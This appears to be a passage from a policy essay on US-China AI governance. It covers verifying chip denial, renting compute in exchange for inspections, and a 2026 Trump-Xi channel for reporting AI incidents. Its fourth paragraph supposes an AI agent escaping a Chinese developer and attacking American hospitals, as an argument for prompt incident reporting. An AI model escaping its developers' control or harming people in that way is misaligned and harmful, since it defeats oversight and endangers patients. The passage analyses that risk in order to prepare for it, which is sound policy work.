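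Denying a developer chips needs checking too, because sellers can smuggle them or rent them out through intermediaries, and a banned developer has every reason to hide what it has. Denial also does nothing about the models that a developer can already train. It can leave the developer with fewer chips but unmonitored, whereas a failed inspection leaves it with more chips than it should have and a certificate it doesn't deserve.

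Selling chips carries a further risk, since China could expel the inspectors after two years and keep the hardware. Rented computing power avoids this, because the provider can cut off a customer that refuses an inspection. It would therefore be more natural to offer in exchange for inspections. The American rule of November 2026 allows for licences, so the Commerce Department could try such an exchange with a single provider before offering anything to China as a whole, though it hasn't proposed this.

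### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have kept talking while the controls have tightened. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to a White House fact sheet reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*. The fact sheet also gives November as the deadline for another exchange.

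A channel of this kind could help under (d). If an agent escaped from a Chinese developer and began attacking American hospitals, Chinese officials could tell the US government that it was an accident and describe how the agent works. That might prevent a military response and would give the hospitals' defenders a head start. How much the channel would help depends on details that the fact sheet doesn't settle, such as what counts as an incident and how soon a government must report one. Bucknall and colleagues recommend cooperation on definitions of this kind, since agreeing on them needn't reveal secrets.

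Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough, although China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the talks. Earlier that week, China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new controls.

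The most specific result concerned weapons. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would go well beyond that agreement if both sides interpret it as Bessent does. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions an agent that escapes during a company's tests.

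The leaders disagree about wider rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said in Shenzhen the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. An international agency with the power to certify countries and withhold chips therefore seems unlikely soon, but a bilateral channel would require much less of either government.

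These meetings are good evidence that chip controls don't have to end official contact. The meetings may also have softened the controls a little. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* relays American media reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits before he travelled. On the day his Commerce Department announced the new rule, he told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there."

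But contact between presidents can't replace contact between the people who train and test models. Beijing can't warn Washington about an accident that Moonshot never reported, and Moonshot's engineers would probably understand such an accident better than any diplomat. Beijing may also hesitate to pass on a report that Washington could use to justify further controls. The two governments could remove that obstacle by agreeing not to base new sanctions on reports made through the channel.
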